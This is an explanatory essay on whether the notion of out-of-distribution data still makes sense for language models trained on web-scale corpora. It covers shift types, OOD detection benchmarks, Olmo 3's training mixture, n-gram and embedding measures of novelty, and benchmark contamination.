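# Whether "out-of-distribution" stays meaningful for models trained on web-scale data

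## What out-of-distribution means and what it is used for

In machine learning, data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not come from a stated reference distribution, usually the one behind a model's training data, and in-distribution if they do. On the classical view, there is reason to trust a model only on inputs like the examples it learned from, so an engineer who could detect other inputs would know when not to trust the output. The idea was developed for classifiers with a short list of labels and one known dataset. Large language models learn from a large part of the public web, which contains something similar to almost any input, and it is an open question whether the term is still useful for them.

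### Distributions and the ways they shift

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its training distribution is the process that produced the labelled photographs, including which animals people photographed, which cameras they used, and how someone labelled the results. We observe only a finite sample from this distribution, called the training set (or, for a model that learns from text, the corpus). The support of the distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. A blurry photograph of a tabby can lie in the support without being in the training set.

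The distribution is written P(X, Y), where X is the photograph and Y is the right label. It is the product of P(X), which describes how often each photograph appears, and P(Y|X), which describes which label is right for a given photograph. Either part can change between training and use.

Covariate shift changes P(X) but leaves P(Y|X) the same. For example, the cat-and-dog classifier might start to receive cartoons, where a cartoon cat still counts as a cat. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. People barely notice the difference, but the classifier may lose much of its accuracy.

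Semantic shift introduces classes that the training labels do not include. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane, while Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use a fox. The classifier can only output "cat" or "dog", so it will be wrong however well it tells the two apart. Researchers often call cases like the fox, which shares a lot with the known classes, near-OOD, and cases like the airplane far-OOD.

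In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, so P(Y|X) moves while P(X) stays the same. Suppose a shelter uses the classifier to send cats to the east wing and dogs to the west wing, and one morning the staff swap the wings. The photographs are the same as yesterday's, but every answer is now wrong. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a more realistic example: whether a news article counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A score that depends only on the image cannot detect this kind of change, because the image is the same.

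The literature does not use these names consistently. Tamang and colleagues, for example, treat "concept shift" and "semantic shift" as the same thing. It seems better to keep them separate, since there is new input to detect in the case of a fox but not a swapped wing. There is also a mathematical reason to separate them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the usual definition of concept shift fails where the supports of the two distributions do not match. One cannot ask how the right answer for an airplane has changed if the old distribution never produced airplanes.

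"Out-of-distribution" is similarly loose. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for any evaluation under a distribution different from the training one, and adds that the label alone does not specify what changed. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining the term as a difference in distribution, because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it only on some kinds. The definition is also very easy to satisfy. If half the training photographs and 60% of the test photographs show dogs, the distributions differ, yet every test photograph could have come from the training distribution.

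*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, gives a much stricter definition. A distribution D_OOD is out-of-distribution relative to a reference D_ID if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region of the data space that holds more than δ of D_OOD's probability and less than any positive ε of D_ID's. Essentially all of D_OOD must therefore fall where D_ID has no probability. Under this definition, the term has meaning only relative to a named reference, so pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals but not for a dataset of labelled vehicles.

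### Why researchers built detectors

A classifier still gives an answer when an input is unlike its training data, and it can assign that answer a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They worried that a medical system could make confident diagnoses in cases it should flag for a doctor. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise the same concern about driving systems, which should warn the driver and hand over control when they encounter a scene unlike anything in training.

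A network should do well on data like its training data, but there are no grounds to expect the same on other data. Out-of-distribution detection therefore gives each input a novelty score, and when the score is high, the system abstains or defers to a human. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) noted that it may be unclear what to ask the human and that there may be no time to ask. Recent work still relies on the reasoning behind detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats detection as part of the case that an autonomous system is safe, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) recommends flagging unfamiliar inputs to today's large general-purpose models for scrutiny too.

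A detector usually consists of a score and a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple score based on the softmax, the last step of a classifier. The softmax turns the classifier's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one across the labels, and the score is the largest of them. For example, the detector might accept the photograph if the cat-and-dog classifier gives "dog" 0.97, but flag it as possibly out-of-distribution if "dog" gets 0.55. Where to set the threshold between those two values depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

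Testing a detector requires examples from outside the dataset, but nobody can collect a fair sample of everything a dataset leaves out. Researchers instead reuse existing datasets, an approach that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits to Hendrycks and Gimpel. The model's held-out test set represents "inside" and a different dataset represents "outside". A typical pairing in Yang and colleagues' survey is CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks) with SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The two datasets must not share any labels.

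The usual measure of success is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detector's hits against its false alarms as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a random foreign input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector reached 0.95 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and photographs of scenes as the foreign one. The classifier still gave its top label an average probability of 72% on those scenes, which is far too confident for pictures that mostly belong to none of its classes. The detector worked because the classifier's confidence was even higher on the familiar images. AUROC therefore measures how well the scores rank inputs, not how many false alarms a given threshold would produce in use, which also depends on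 how rare foreign inputs are.

The AUROC also depends heavily on which foreign dataset the researcher picks. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. With the same network and detection score, the AUROC was 0.80 when the foreign text was tweets, but 0.61, not far above guessing, when it was weblogs, whose prose is closer to a newspaper's. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the foreign dataset.

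### Being familiar and being right

Those benchmarks test whether a method can tell which dataset an input came from, but the doctor and the driver wanted to know whether the model was about to make a mistake. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept the two problems separate and tried the same score on each. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that identifying the dataset was only ever a stand-in for predicting mistakes, and they define a region for each problem.

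The in-distribution region, D_ID, contains every input that comes from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope, D_f, contains every input on which the model f is correct. D_ID depends on the task and the training data, while D_f also depends on the model, so two networks trained on the same photographs share one D_ID but will probably have different scopes. An input can be inside or outside each region, which gives four cases.

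| Input | Cat-and-dog example | What a perfect OOD detector does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, answered correctly | An ordinary photograph of a dog; the model answers "dog" | Accepts it, and a right answer goes through |
| Familiar, answered wrongly | An ordinary photograph of a fluffy dog; the model answers "cat" | Accepts it, and an error goes through |
| Foreign, answered correctly | A cartoon dog; the model answers "dog" | Rejects it, and a right answer is lost |
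| Foreign, answered wrongly | An airplane; the model answers "dog" | Rejects it, and stops an error |

Of the two mismatches, accepting the fluffy dog makes the system less safe, and rejecting the cartoon dog makes it less useful. Both would remain even if the detector were flawless, because they follow from the definition it applies.

An input from a new class cannot be both foreign and correctly classified. A classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about an airplane. Yang and colleagues describe the detection of new classes as the mainstream of the field, so the standard benchmarks mostly test detectors in the one setting where foreign inputs are always misclassified. This may partly explain why foreignness seemed a reasonable stand-in for error for so long.

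The term "out-of-distribution" is awkward to apply to covariate shift. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and recording the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a common type of image network. Accuracy is 0.937 on the original images (brightness factor 1), 0.804 at factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3, and 0.379 at factor 4.

No step in that sequence is the obvious boundary. A detector that rejects every image at factor 2 discards about four right answers for every error it stops. Rejecting everything at factor 3 still discards slightly more right answers than errors. At factor 4 most answers are wrong, but the network's accuracy remains well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and some images are so washed out that their labels may no longer fit. About 6% of the answers on the unaltered originals are also wrong, and a detector of foreign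 inputs has no basis for rejecting those. Guérin and colleagues set the brightness at factor 3 for their own experiments on whether monitors catch errors.

They do consider a definition with a clear cutoff, which calls a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit that the user chooses. With a limit of 0.9, the brightened images are OOD from factor 2 onwards, with 0.8 from factor 3, and with 0.5 only at factor 4. This definition is clear, but it applies to a whole set of images, while a detector has to judge them one at a time. It also makes "out-of-distribution" mean only that the model does badly, so the term can no longer explain why the model does badly, which is what made the idea attractive.

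Zhang and colleagues instead define the boundary by the classifier's list of labels, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still in-distribution if "dog" is on the list. By that rule all four brightness levels are in-distribution, including the one where the network is wrong more often than right. Yang and colleagues say the boundary depends on the application, since most image classifiers should cope with a change of style, while a medical one may do better to refuse anything that departs from its training data. These may be sensible decisions about what a system should attempt, but they do not come from the data. Guérin and colleagues say that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution, because even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in the geometric sense and so require the model to extrapolate.

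### What changes at web scale

All these conventions depend on a closed list of classes and a dataset that people can inspect, both of which a cat-and-dog classifier has. Anyone can check the list to settle whether a fox is a new class, and can use the dataset to at least argue about how close a cartoon is to the training photographs.

A language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes to choose from, so it can write "fox" when given a description of a fox. Benchmarks built on new classes rule out correct answers to unfamiliar inputs by design, but a free-text model can give them. A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs may therefore reject many correct answers, though how many has to be measured by experiment.

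"In-distribution" also stops describing what a model learned from when the model was pretrained on other data. Zhang and colleagues' protocol trains the classifier on the in-distribution training images, but a footnote exempts CLIP and DINOv2, two large image models that had already learned from huge collections of other pictures. For those models, the term refers only to the dataset chosen for the benchmark. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says that the breadth of language models' training data has blurred the boundary between inside and outside the distribution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that once a model is deployed interactively, the distribution of inputs also depends partly on the model's own behaviour, because its outputs affect the inputs it receives next.

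Foundation models also have no single training distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that these models go through several training stages, each with its own data: pretraining on a broad corpus, then further rounds on demonstrations and on human preferences. An input can therefore be in-distribution for one stage and out-of-distribution for another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the later instruction data. If the model fails on it, it has failed to follow the instruction but may still know the relevant code. Where a developer does not disclose the data, outsiders may be unable to check whether an input is in-distribution for any stage.

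## What the training distribution of a web-scale model is

The cat-and-dog classifier learned from one folder of photographs, but a large language model learns in stages, and its developers choose a different mix of data for each one.

### From crawl to finished model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training stages for one family of language models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the models with their data and code, so outsiders can check the proportions.

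The team started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots ran to the end of 2024 and contained 252.6 billion documents. The team filtered out spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not label as English. About 15% of the documents remained.

Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining text. The team removed these, then removed near-copies and long passages that recurred across pages, such as headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion documents. De-duplication makes training more efficient, but it also discards information about how often people repeated a text, so a notice that appeared on a million websites now counts about the same as a diary that appeared on one.

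Next, the team decided how much of each kind of text to use. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, using a quality classifier that gave higher scores to pages resembling chatbot conversations, instruction data and answers from a forum for simple explanations. They trained many tiny models on different blends, measured each one on benchmark tasks, and fitted a regression to predict the scores from the blend. They picked the blend with the best predicted scores, which gave far more weight to science and software. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

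The result, in tokens (words or pieces of words), looks like this:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
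| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The model saw the code about three times on average, and the mathematical pages more than four times. Only about one in eighty of the crawled web documents contributed any tokens, though many of the others were copies. The training distribution is therefore a selection from the web that scored well on benchmarks, rather than "the distribution of the web" in any simple sense.

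Developers often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a text was in a model's training data, describes it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate (the size of each update) falls. For Olmo 3, this mixture was 100 billion tokens. About 57.5% of it came from sources the team labels synthetic, including maths problems, question-and-answer pairs made from Reddit and Wikipedia text, and step-by-step reasoning written by other language models, one of which was Google's Gemini. Outsiders can read the Gemini text in the mixture but cannot inspect the data that shaped Gemini. Olmo 3 learned to handle long documents in a final pretraining stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size.

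Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, this took three steps:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate demonstrations. The prompts came partly from real conversations with chatbots, and other models wrote the reasoning.
- In preference tuning, the model received pairs of answers, one better than the other, and training made the better one more likely.
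- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to a set of prompts, a grader scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. For a maths problem, the grader can simply check the final answer.

In the last step of training, the prompts stay the same, but the model's answers are also data and change as the model changes, so there is no fixed body of text. Ettinger and colleagues first ran this step for 750 updates on their 32-billion-parameter model, and later continued to 2,300 with more passes over the same dataset. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The list of prompts would be the same for both versions of the model, even though their training differed.

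Most developers publish much less than this. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. Of the 27 releases that offer the weights but little of the data or code, 23 adequately state the size of the corpus, but none adequately breaks it down by domain. Three of the other 14 do. No release met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and test sets, although some developers had reported overlap for selected benchmarks. Developers can also disclose less over time. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the model's data sources and their sampling proportions, while its later reports gave only broader descriptions.

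That audit does not cover closed models. Islam and Zaman cite an earlier study of OpenAI's documentation for its GPT models, which found that the documentation became clearer about limitations and uses but less transparent about development. People outside the companies that make closed models cannot compile a table like the one above for them.

### The corpus, the process and the model

Even with full disclosure, "the training distribution" could mean at least three things. It could mean the corpus, which is a finite list of documents. It could mean the process that produced the corpus, including the crawl, filters and sampling. Or it could mean the distribution the model learned, which is the probability it assigns to each text.

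If a text is in-distribution only when it appears in the training corpus, then almost every prompt a user types is out-of-distribution, as is the weather report a local newspaper will publish tomorrow.

Whether the report belongs to the process depends on how we describe the process. The report is included if we describe the process as "English web pages that pass the filters", but excluded if we add "and that existed by December 2024". Both descriptions fit the same corpus, so we cannot use the data to choose between them.

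The learned distribution gives a third answer. A language model assigns a text x, made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the probability

p_θ(x) = p_θ(x₁) · p_θ(x₂ | x₁) · … · p_θ(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Weather reports are formulaic, so each factor will usually be fairly high, and the report looks familiar. But each factor also comes from a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero. The support of the learned distribution is therefore every possible string of tokens, and by the strict definition that Zhang and colleagues use, under which OOD data must fall where the reference has no probability, nothing could ever be out-of-distribution for a language model. We can only ask how probable a text is.

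The three meanings also disagree on other inputs, and in different directions:

| Input | In the corpus? | Could the process produce it? | Probable under the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomorrow's weather report | No | Depends on how we describe the process | Yes |
| A random password that appears on one page of the training data | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| A Finnish poem from 2020, with an English-only filter | No, unless the filter made a mistake | The crawl could, but the filter should remove it | Probably not |
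| A new maths solution in the style that reinforcement learning rewarded | No | The crawl almost certainly could not, but reinforcement learning could | Yes |

Which of the three to use depends on the question. Someone looking for memorised text needs the corpus, while someone who wants to know how the model will continue a prompt might care more about the learned distribution. A popular misconception can be very probable under all three, so a high probability doesn't show that a statement is true.

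### A source with a share of one in a billion

The process that produces a corpus is roughly a mixture. Each source i has its own distribution p_i and a weight w_i, the share of tokens that it supplies. The probability of a text is then

p(x) = Σ w_i p_i(x), where the weights sum to 1.

According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly documented text in over 1,000 languages. Suppose a newsletter for people who repair a discontinued make of loom has a weight of one in a billion in a corpus of that size. It would supply 15,000 tokens, or perhaps 11,000 English words. The same share would supply 2,000 tokens to the smallest corpus compared in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) and 36,000 to the largest, which is Qwen 3's.

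The newsletter is in the support of p, because p(x) is above zero whenever w_i and p_i(x) both are, however small w_i is. But it may not be in the corpus. If each issue is 15,000 tokens long, a corpus of this size will contain one issue on average, and with independent draws there is about a 37% chance that it will contain none.

How bad is it for a source to be this rare? Less bad than it looks, for a model that has learned the mixture perfectly. Since p(x) is at least w_i p_i(x), we have

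−log₂ p(x) ≤ −log₂ p_i(x) + log₂(1/w_i).

The left side is the number of bits an ideal model of the whole mixture needs to encode x. The first term on the right is the number an ideal specialist in loom newsletters would need. The gap is at most log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits for the whole document, which is 0.03 bits per token if the document has 1,000 tokens. A few sentences are enough to identify the source as the loom newsletter, and from then on the mixture model predicts about as well as the specialist.

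A real model may need far more than 15,000 tokens to learn p_i. Training also provides very little pressure to learn it, because an extra bit of loss per token on the newsletter raises the average loss over the mixture by only a billionth of a bit. The newsletter is in-distribution by any test based on support, but the model may still have learned almost nothing about this particular loom. It will probably handle the newsletter's grammar, because the other sources are full of English, but do less well with the part numbers.

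So "in or out" becomes a matter of degree, which depends on the source's weight, how much the source shares with the rest of the corpus, and when the model sees the text. Judging how much it shares requires some measure of closeness to the corpus. Timing and content both matter in the case of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Mid-training supplied under 2% of the tokens the model had seen by that point, yet its combined maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Those tokens were chosen to improve maths and came late, at a falling learning rate, and a token count for the whole of training would show neither fact.

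### What the test loss leaves open

Test loss measures how well a model predicts held-out text from the training process. Comparing models by test loss might avoid these problems, since two models with the same low loss have perhaps learned the same thing.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that they need not have. The gap between a model q's expected test loss and the best possible loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

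KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The loss weights each text by its probability under p, so a text with p(x) = 0 contributes nothing. A language model still has to produce a next token after a prompt that the training process would never generate, but the loss does not constrain which one.

Reizinger and colleagues give the example of a toy language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules, that the counts match and that the a's come first. A prompt that starts with b breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero. Given such a prompt, one model might still follow the first rule by adding a's until the counts match, while another might write b's forever. Both could predict strings in the language perfectly, so no amount of test data from it would distinguish them. What a model does with such a prompt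 then depends on things like its architecture and the training algorithm, which is why Reizinger and colleagues want more research on those.

Hardly any sensible prompt has a probability of exactly zero under a process that includes much of the web, but very unlikely prompts barely affect a model's average loss. If the loom newsletter has a weight of one in a billion, two models could differ by 100 bits per token on it and by only a ten-millionth of a bit in their average loss, a difference no realistic test set would detect. The models people actually train have similar architectures and similar data, so they may well extrapolate in similar ways, but establishing this would require testing them on unusual inputs, since the test loss cannot show it.

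### What to do with the term

Another option is to choose a narrower reference distribution. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot could use last month's customer messages as its reference and flag new messages that look unlike them. The bank can sample these messages without help from the model's developer. Zhang and colleagues take the same approach with CLIP and DINOv2.

The reference now describes the bank's customers, not what the model has learned. A request for a sonnet about overdrafts is very unusual, but the model might write a good one. If the bank changes its fees, hundreds of ordinary-looking questions about fees could get wrong answers. A detector built on traffic helps the bank notice when customers start doing something new, which the model may or may not handle badly.

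Researchers can also work with models whose training data is public. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with intermediate checkpoints and training code, so that people with little computing power can study how language models learn. With models this small, researchers can test claims about novelty by searching the training data or by retraining a model without part of it.

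This approach is limited by the small size of the models. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use small models to guide decisions about Olmo 3, but found that such models can score no better than chance on some benchmarks. They had to replace those scores with a smoother measure, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If a small model cannot do a task at all, we cannot use it to test whether a large model's success depends on having seen similar examples. Knowing the training data also does not settle how close a document must be to a test item to count as a similar example.

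In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images, and define "out-of-distribution" relative to the model. They argue that testing on new categories no longer works, because nobody can verify that a category was absent from undisclosed training data, and that collecting very rare objects would not guarantee novelty either. They propose instead that an object in an image is out-of-distribution if the model is unlikely to have learned it well in training. They expect this for objects that are peripheral to the scene or appear in an unusual form.

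To find such objects, they use two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well an image matches a caption. In theory, a perfectly trained model of this type gives the score

f(x, c) = τ · log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))] + b(x),

where x is the image, c is the caption, τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which is high when the image and caption occur together more often than chance would predict. A low score therefore suggests that the image provides little evidence for the caption.

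Lin and colleagues took labelled photographs from two general collections (COCO and LVIS) and two collections of street scenes for self-driving cars (nuScenes and Cityscapes). They used two models to score each image-label pair, and a model flagged a pair if it scored the pair below 0.05 or scored a wrong label above the right one. Pairs flagged by only one model formed the easier OOD set, and pairs flagged by both formed the harder one. People then checked samples by hand. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, which ask whether an object is present in the image or whether it is absent.

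They tested ten models. GPT-4o scored 92% on the unflagged pairs, 73% on the easier OOD set and 65% on the harder one, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini scored 91%, 72% and 64%. Across all ten, accuracy fell by 22 to 33 points from the unflagged pairs to the harder set. The models often failed to detect objects that were present. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, found 84% of the unflagged objects but only 41% of those in the harder set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder set to 73%, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy even on the unflagged pairs, from 92% to 78%.

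These are real failures on common objects, and the selection does not seem to depend much on the choice of scoring models. When Lin and colleagues replaced one or both scoring models on the COCO images, the accuracies of the four models they retested changed by about two points at most. It is less clear whether the failures are related to the training distribution. The photographs are ordinary, and Lin and colleagues list COCO among the datasets that developers often use to train these models. A bicycle half hidden behind a van might be hard simply because little of it is visible.

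Lin and colleagues do offer evidence about training data for open models. In their statistical analysis, 49 out of 50 had negligible overlap between their training corpora and a comparable set of flagged pairs, with a tolerance of 5%. They cannot run this check on closed models, so they infer from the drop in accuracy that the pairs are out-of-distribution (OOD). The same drop therefore cannot also show how closed models handle OOD data. The choice of two scoring models has a similar problem. Accuracy was lowest with two and rose for most models with three, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign that two came closest to the models' true OOD data. This reasoning is close to using the definition that Guérin and colleagues considered, in which "out-of-distribution" just means that the model does badly.

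Wang and colleagues' example of a coding instruction in an unusual format suggests that the reference distribution should include the prompt template, the required answer format and the rule for extracting and grading the answer, as well as the question. Any of these may be unfamiliar to the model. Ettinger and colleagues kept structured tasks such as question-and-answer pairs out of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, partly because such data have an outsized effect on benchmark results. They also cite earlier work in which fixing a prompt template improved scores by more than reinforcement learning did. If the template can matter that much, a low score on a set of questions may be weak evidence that the questions themselves were new to the model.

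But this makes the reference distribution very fine-grained. Ten templates, five answer formats and four grading rules already give 200 combinations for each question, and nobody knows how often each one occurs in training. Almost every real use would be out-of-distribution in some respect. Unlike the template and answer format, the grading rule may be hidden from the model. Changing a hidden rule is a concept shift, like the swapped shelter wings, so a novelty score cannot detect it.

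Farquhar and Gal propose replacing the single label "out-of-distribution" with four. A transformed distribution applies some change to the original one, such as brightening every photograph. A related distribution shares some structure with the original, as photographs of the same animals from another country might. A complement distribution contains what the original leaves out, such as an airplane for a cat-and-dog classifier. A synthetic distribution is one that researchers construct artificially. Farquhar and Gal want authors to state which of these they mean.

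Their labels still need a reference, and some fit web-scale models better than others. "Transformed" works well because anyone can translate or misspell a set of questions. "Complement" is much harder to use when the corpus is undisclosed or contains a little of almost everything, and "related" could describe nearly any text a person would write. These problems affect the advice to state the shift less than they affect the labels. Descriptions such as "English news published after the last crawl", "the same questions in a format that the instruction data lack" and "messages unlike last month's traffic" can be checked, unlike "out-of-distribution" on its own.

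## Measuring how close an input is to the training data

Every word in the sentence "The plumber left the spare key under a frozen trout behind the library" is common, but the full sentence almost certainly doesn't appear in any training corpus. A search by meaning would probably still find close matches, since plenty of people have written about where to hide a spare key.

The sentence resembles something in the training data if we compare words or meanings, but not if we compare long sequences. We therefore have to choose a measure before we can say whether the two are similar.

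### Exact sequences

The strictest measures look for the same tokens in the same order. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, define the n-novelty of a text Q relative to a corpus C as

n-novelty(Q) = (number of n-grams in Q that do not occur in C) / (number of n-grams in Q).

They give an example with letters as tokens. If the corpus contains only "hello" and "world" and the text is "lloyd", one of the text's five letters is new (the y), as are two of its four pairs of adjacent letters, two of its three triples and both of its runs of four.

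They then measured real text against the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and email. For new human writing, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date. The Pile contains both kinds of text, so these samples are about as in-distribution as new writing can be. Only 5% of their two-token runs were absent from the Pile, but 98% of their ten-token runs were. Whether the trout sentence counts as familiar or new therefore depends on the run length, n.

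The Pile's own validation set, which is supposed to be held out, looked much less novel. When its documents were cut to 1,000 tokens, a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% appeared there in full. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to contamination, so a random held-out split of a web corpus may be a poor sample of unseen text.

Searching trillions of tokens for long runs requires an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) sorts every suffix of the corpus (the text from each token onwards) in dictionary order. All occurrences of a phrase are then adjacent in the list, so a computer can count them by quickly finding the first and last and subtracting their positions. Counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes under 20 milliseconds on average.

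With this index, they could check how much of the context before each token also occurs in the corpus. For the token at position i, they define the effective n as

n = max{n′ : count(w_{i−n′+1} … w_{i−1}) > 0},

which is one more than the length of the longest matching run that ends just before the token. They measured held-out human text against the Pile, after removing training documents that overlapped with it too much. The median effective n was 7. They also predicted each token by looking up what had followed the matching run in the corpus. This gave the true next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, and in more than 75% of cases where the effective n was at least 16. Long exact matches are very informative about what comes next, but most tokens don't have one.

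*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) runs this kind of search on a model's answers. It finds the longest spans of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, and discards any span that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the spans whose tokens are least likely to occur together by chance, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. When an OLMo model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the tool found one step of its calculation verbatim in the post-training data. This doesn't show that the model copied the step, since a model that can calculate would write the same thing. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of an answer.

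Exact matching is also the usual way to check whether test questions have leaked into a corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text and scored each test item by

η = (number of its 50-character substrings that occur in the corpus) / (number of its 50-character substrings),

with a substring starting at each word. They call an item clean if η is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. The trout sentence has 71 characters and therefore five such substrings. If none of them occurs in the corpus, η is zero and the sentence is clean.

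Measured contamination was as high as 40% in SQuAD, a reading test. For tests of this type, the search covered only the passage, not the question, so a match shows that the passage is in the corpus but not whether the model has seen the question.

Rewording easily defeats these measures. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs that had their variables renamed but were still easy for a person to recognise. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but poorly on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name broke the match, and the remaining fragments were so short that many unrelated files contained them too.

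### Embeddings

An embedding model converts a text x into a list of numbers e(x), and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two texts is by the cosine of the angle between their lists,

cos(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The closeness of an input to a corpus is then its highest cosine with any document in it. Studies of CLIP use the same kind of nearest-neighbour measure on images.

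Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used embeddings to look for semantic duplicates, training items that express the same content as a test item in different words. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data. They then used a language model to check whether the closest matches were duplicates.

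Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each training dataset. Counting matches from all the datasets, 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems, also had at least one duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues ran GPT-3's 13-gram filter, which relies on exact matching, on the duplicates they had confirmed. It caught 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs.

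Embeddings have the opposite weakness, because they find neighbours that share a topic and little else. The judge accepted 60–85% of pairs with a cosine above 0.8, but almost none at the low end of the range checked, which was already the top 0.1% of all matches. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems. The nearest neighbours of the trout sentence could easily be advice columns about spare keys that don't mention fish, which is the only odd thing about the sentence.

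Training on a close neighbour may not have the same effect as training on a true duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. When they fine-tuned on the closest items in the corpus instead, accuracy barely changed. They conclude that topical similarity alone does not produce the gain. For MuSR this is a weak test, though, because even the closest items were not very close, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

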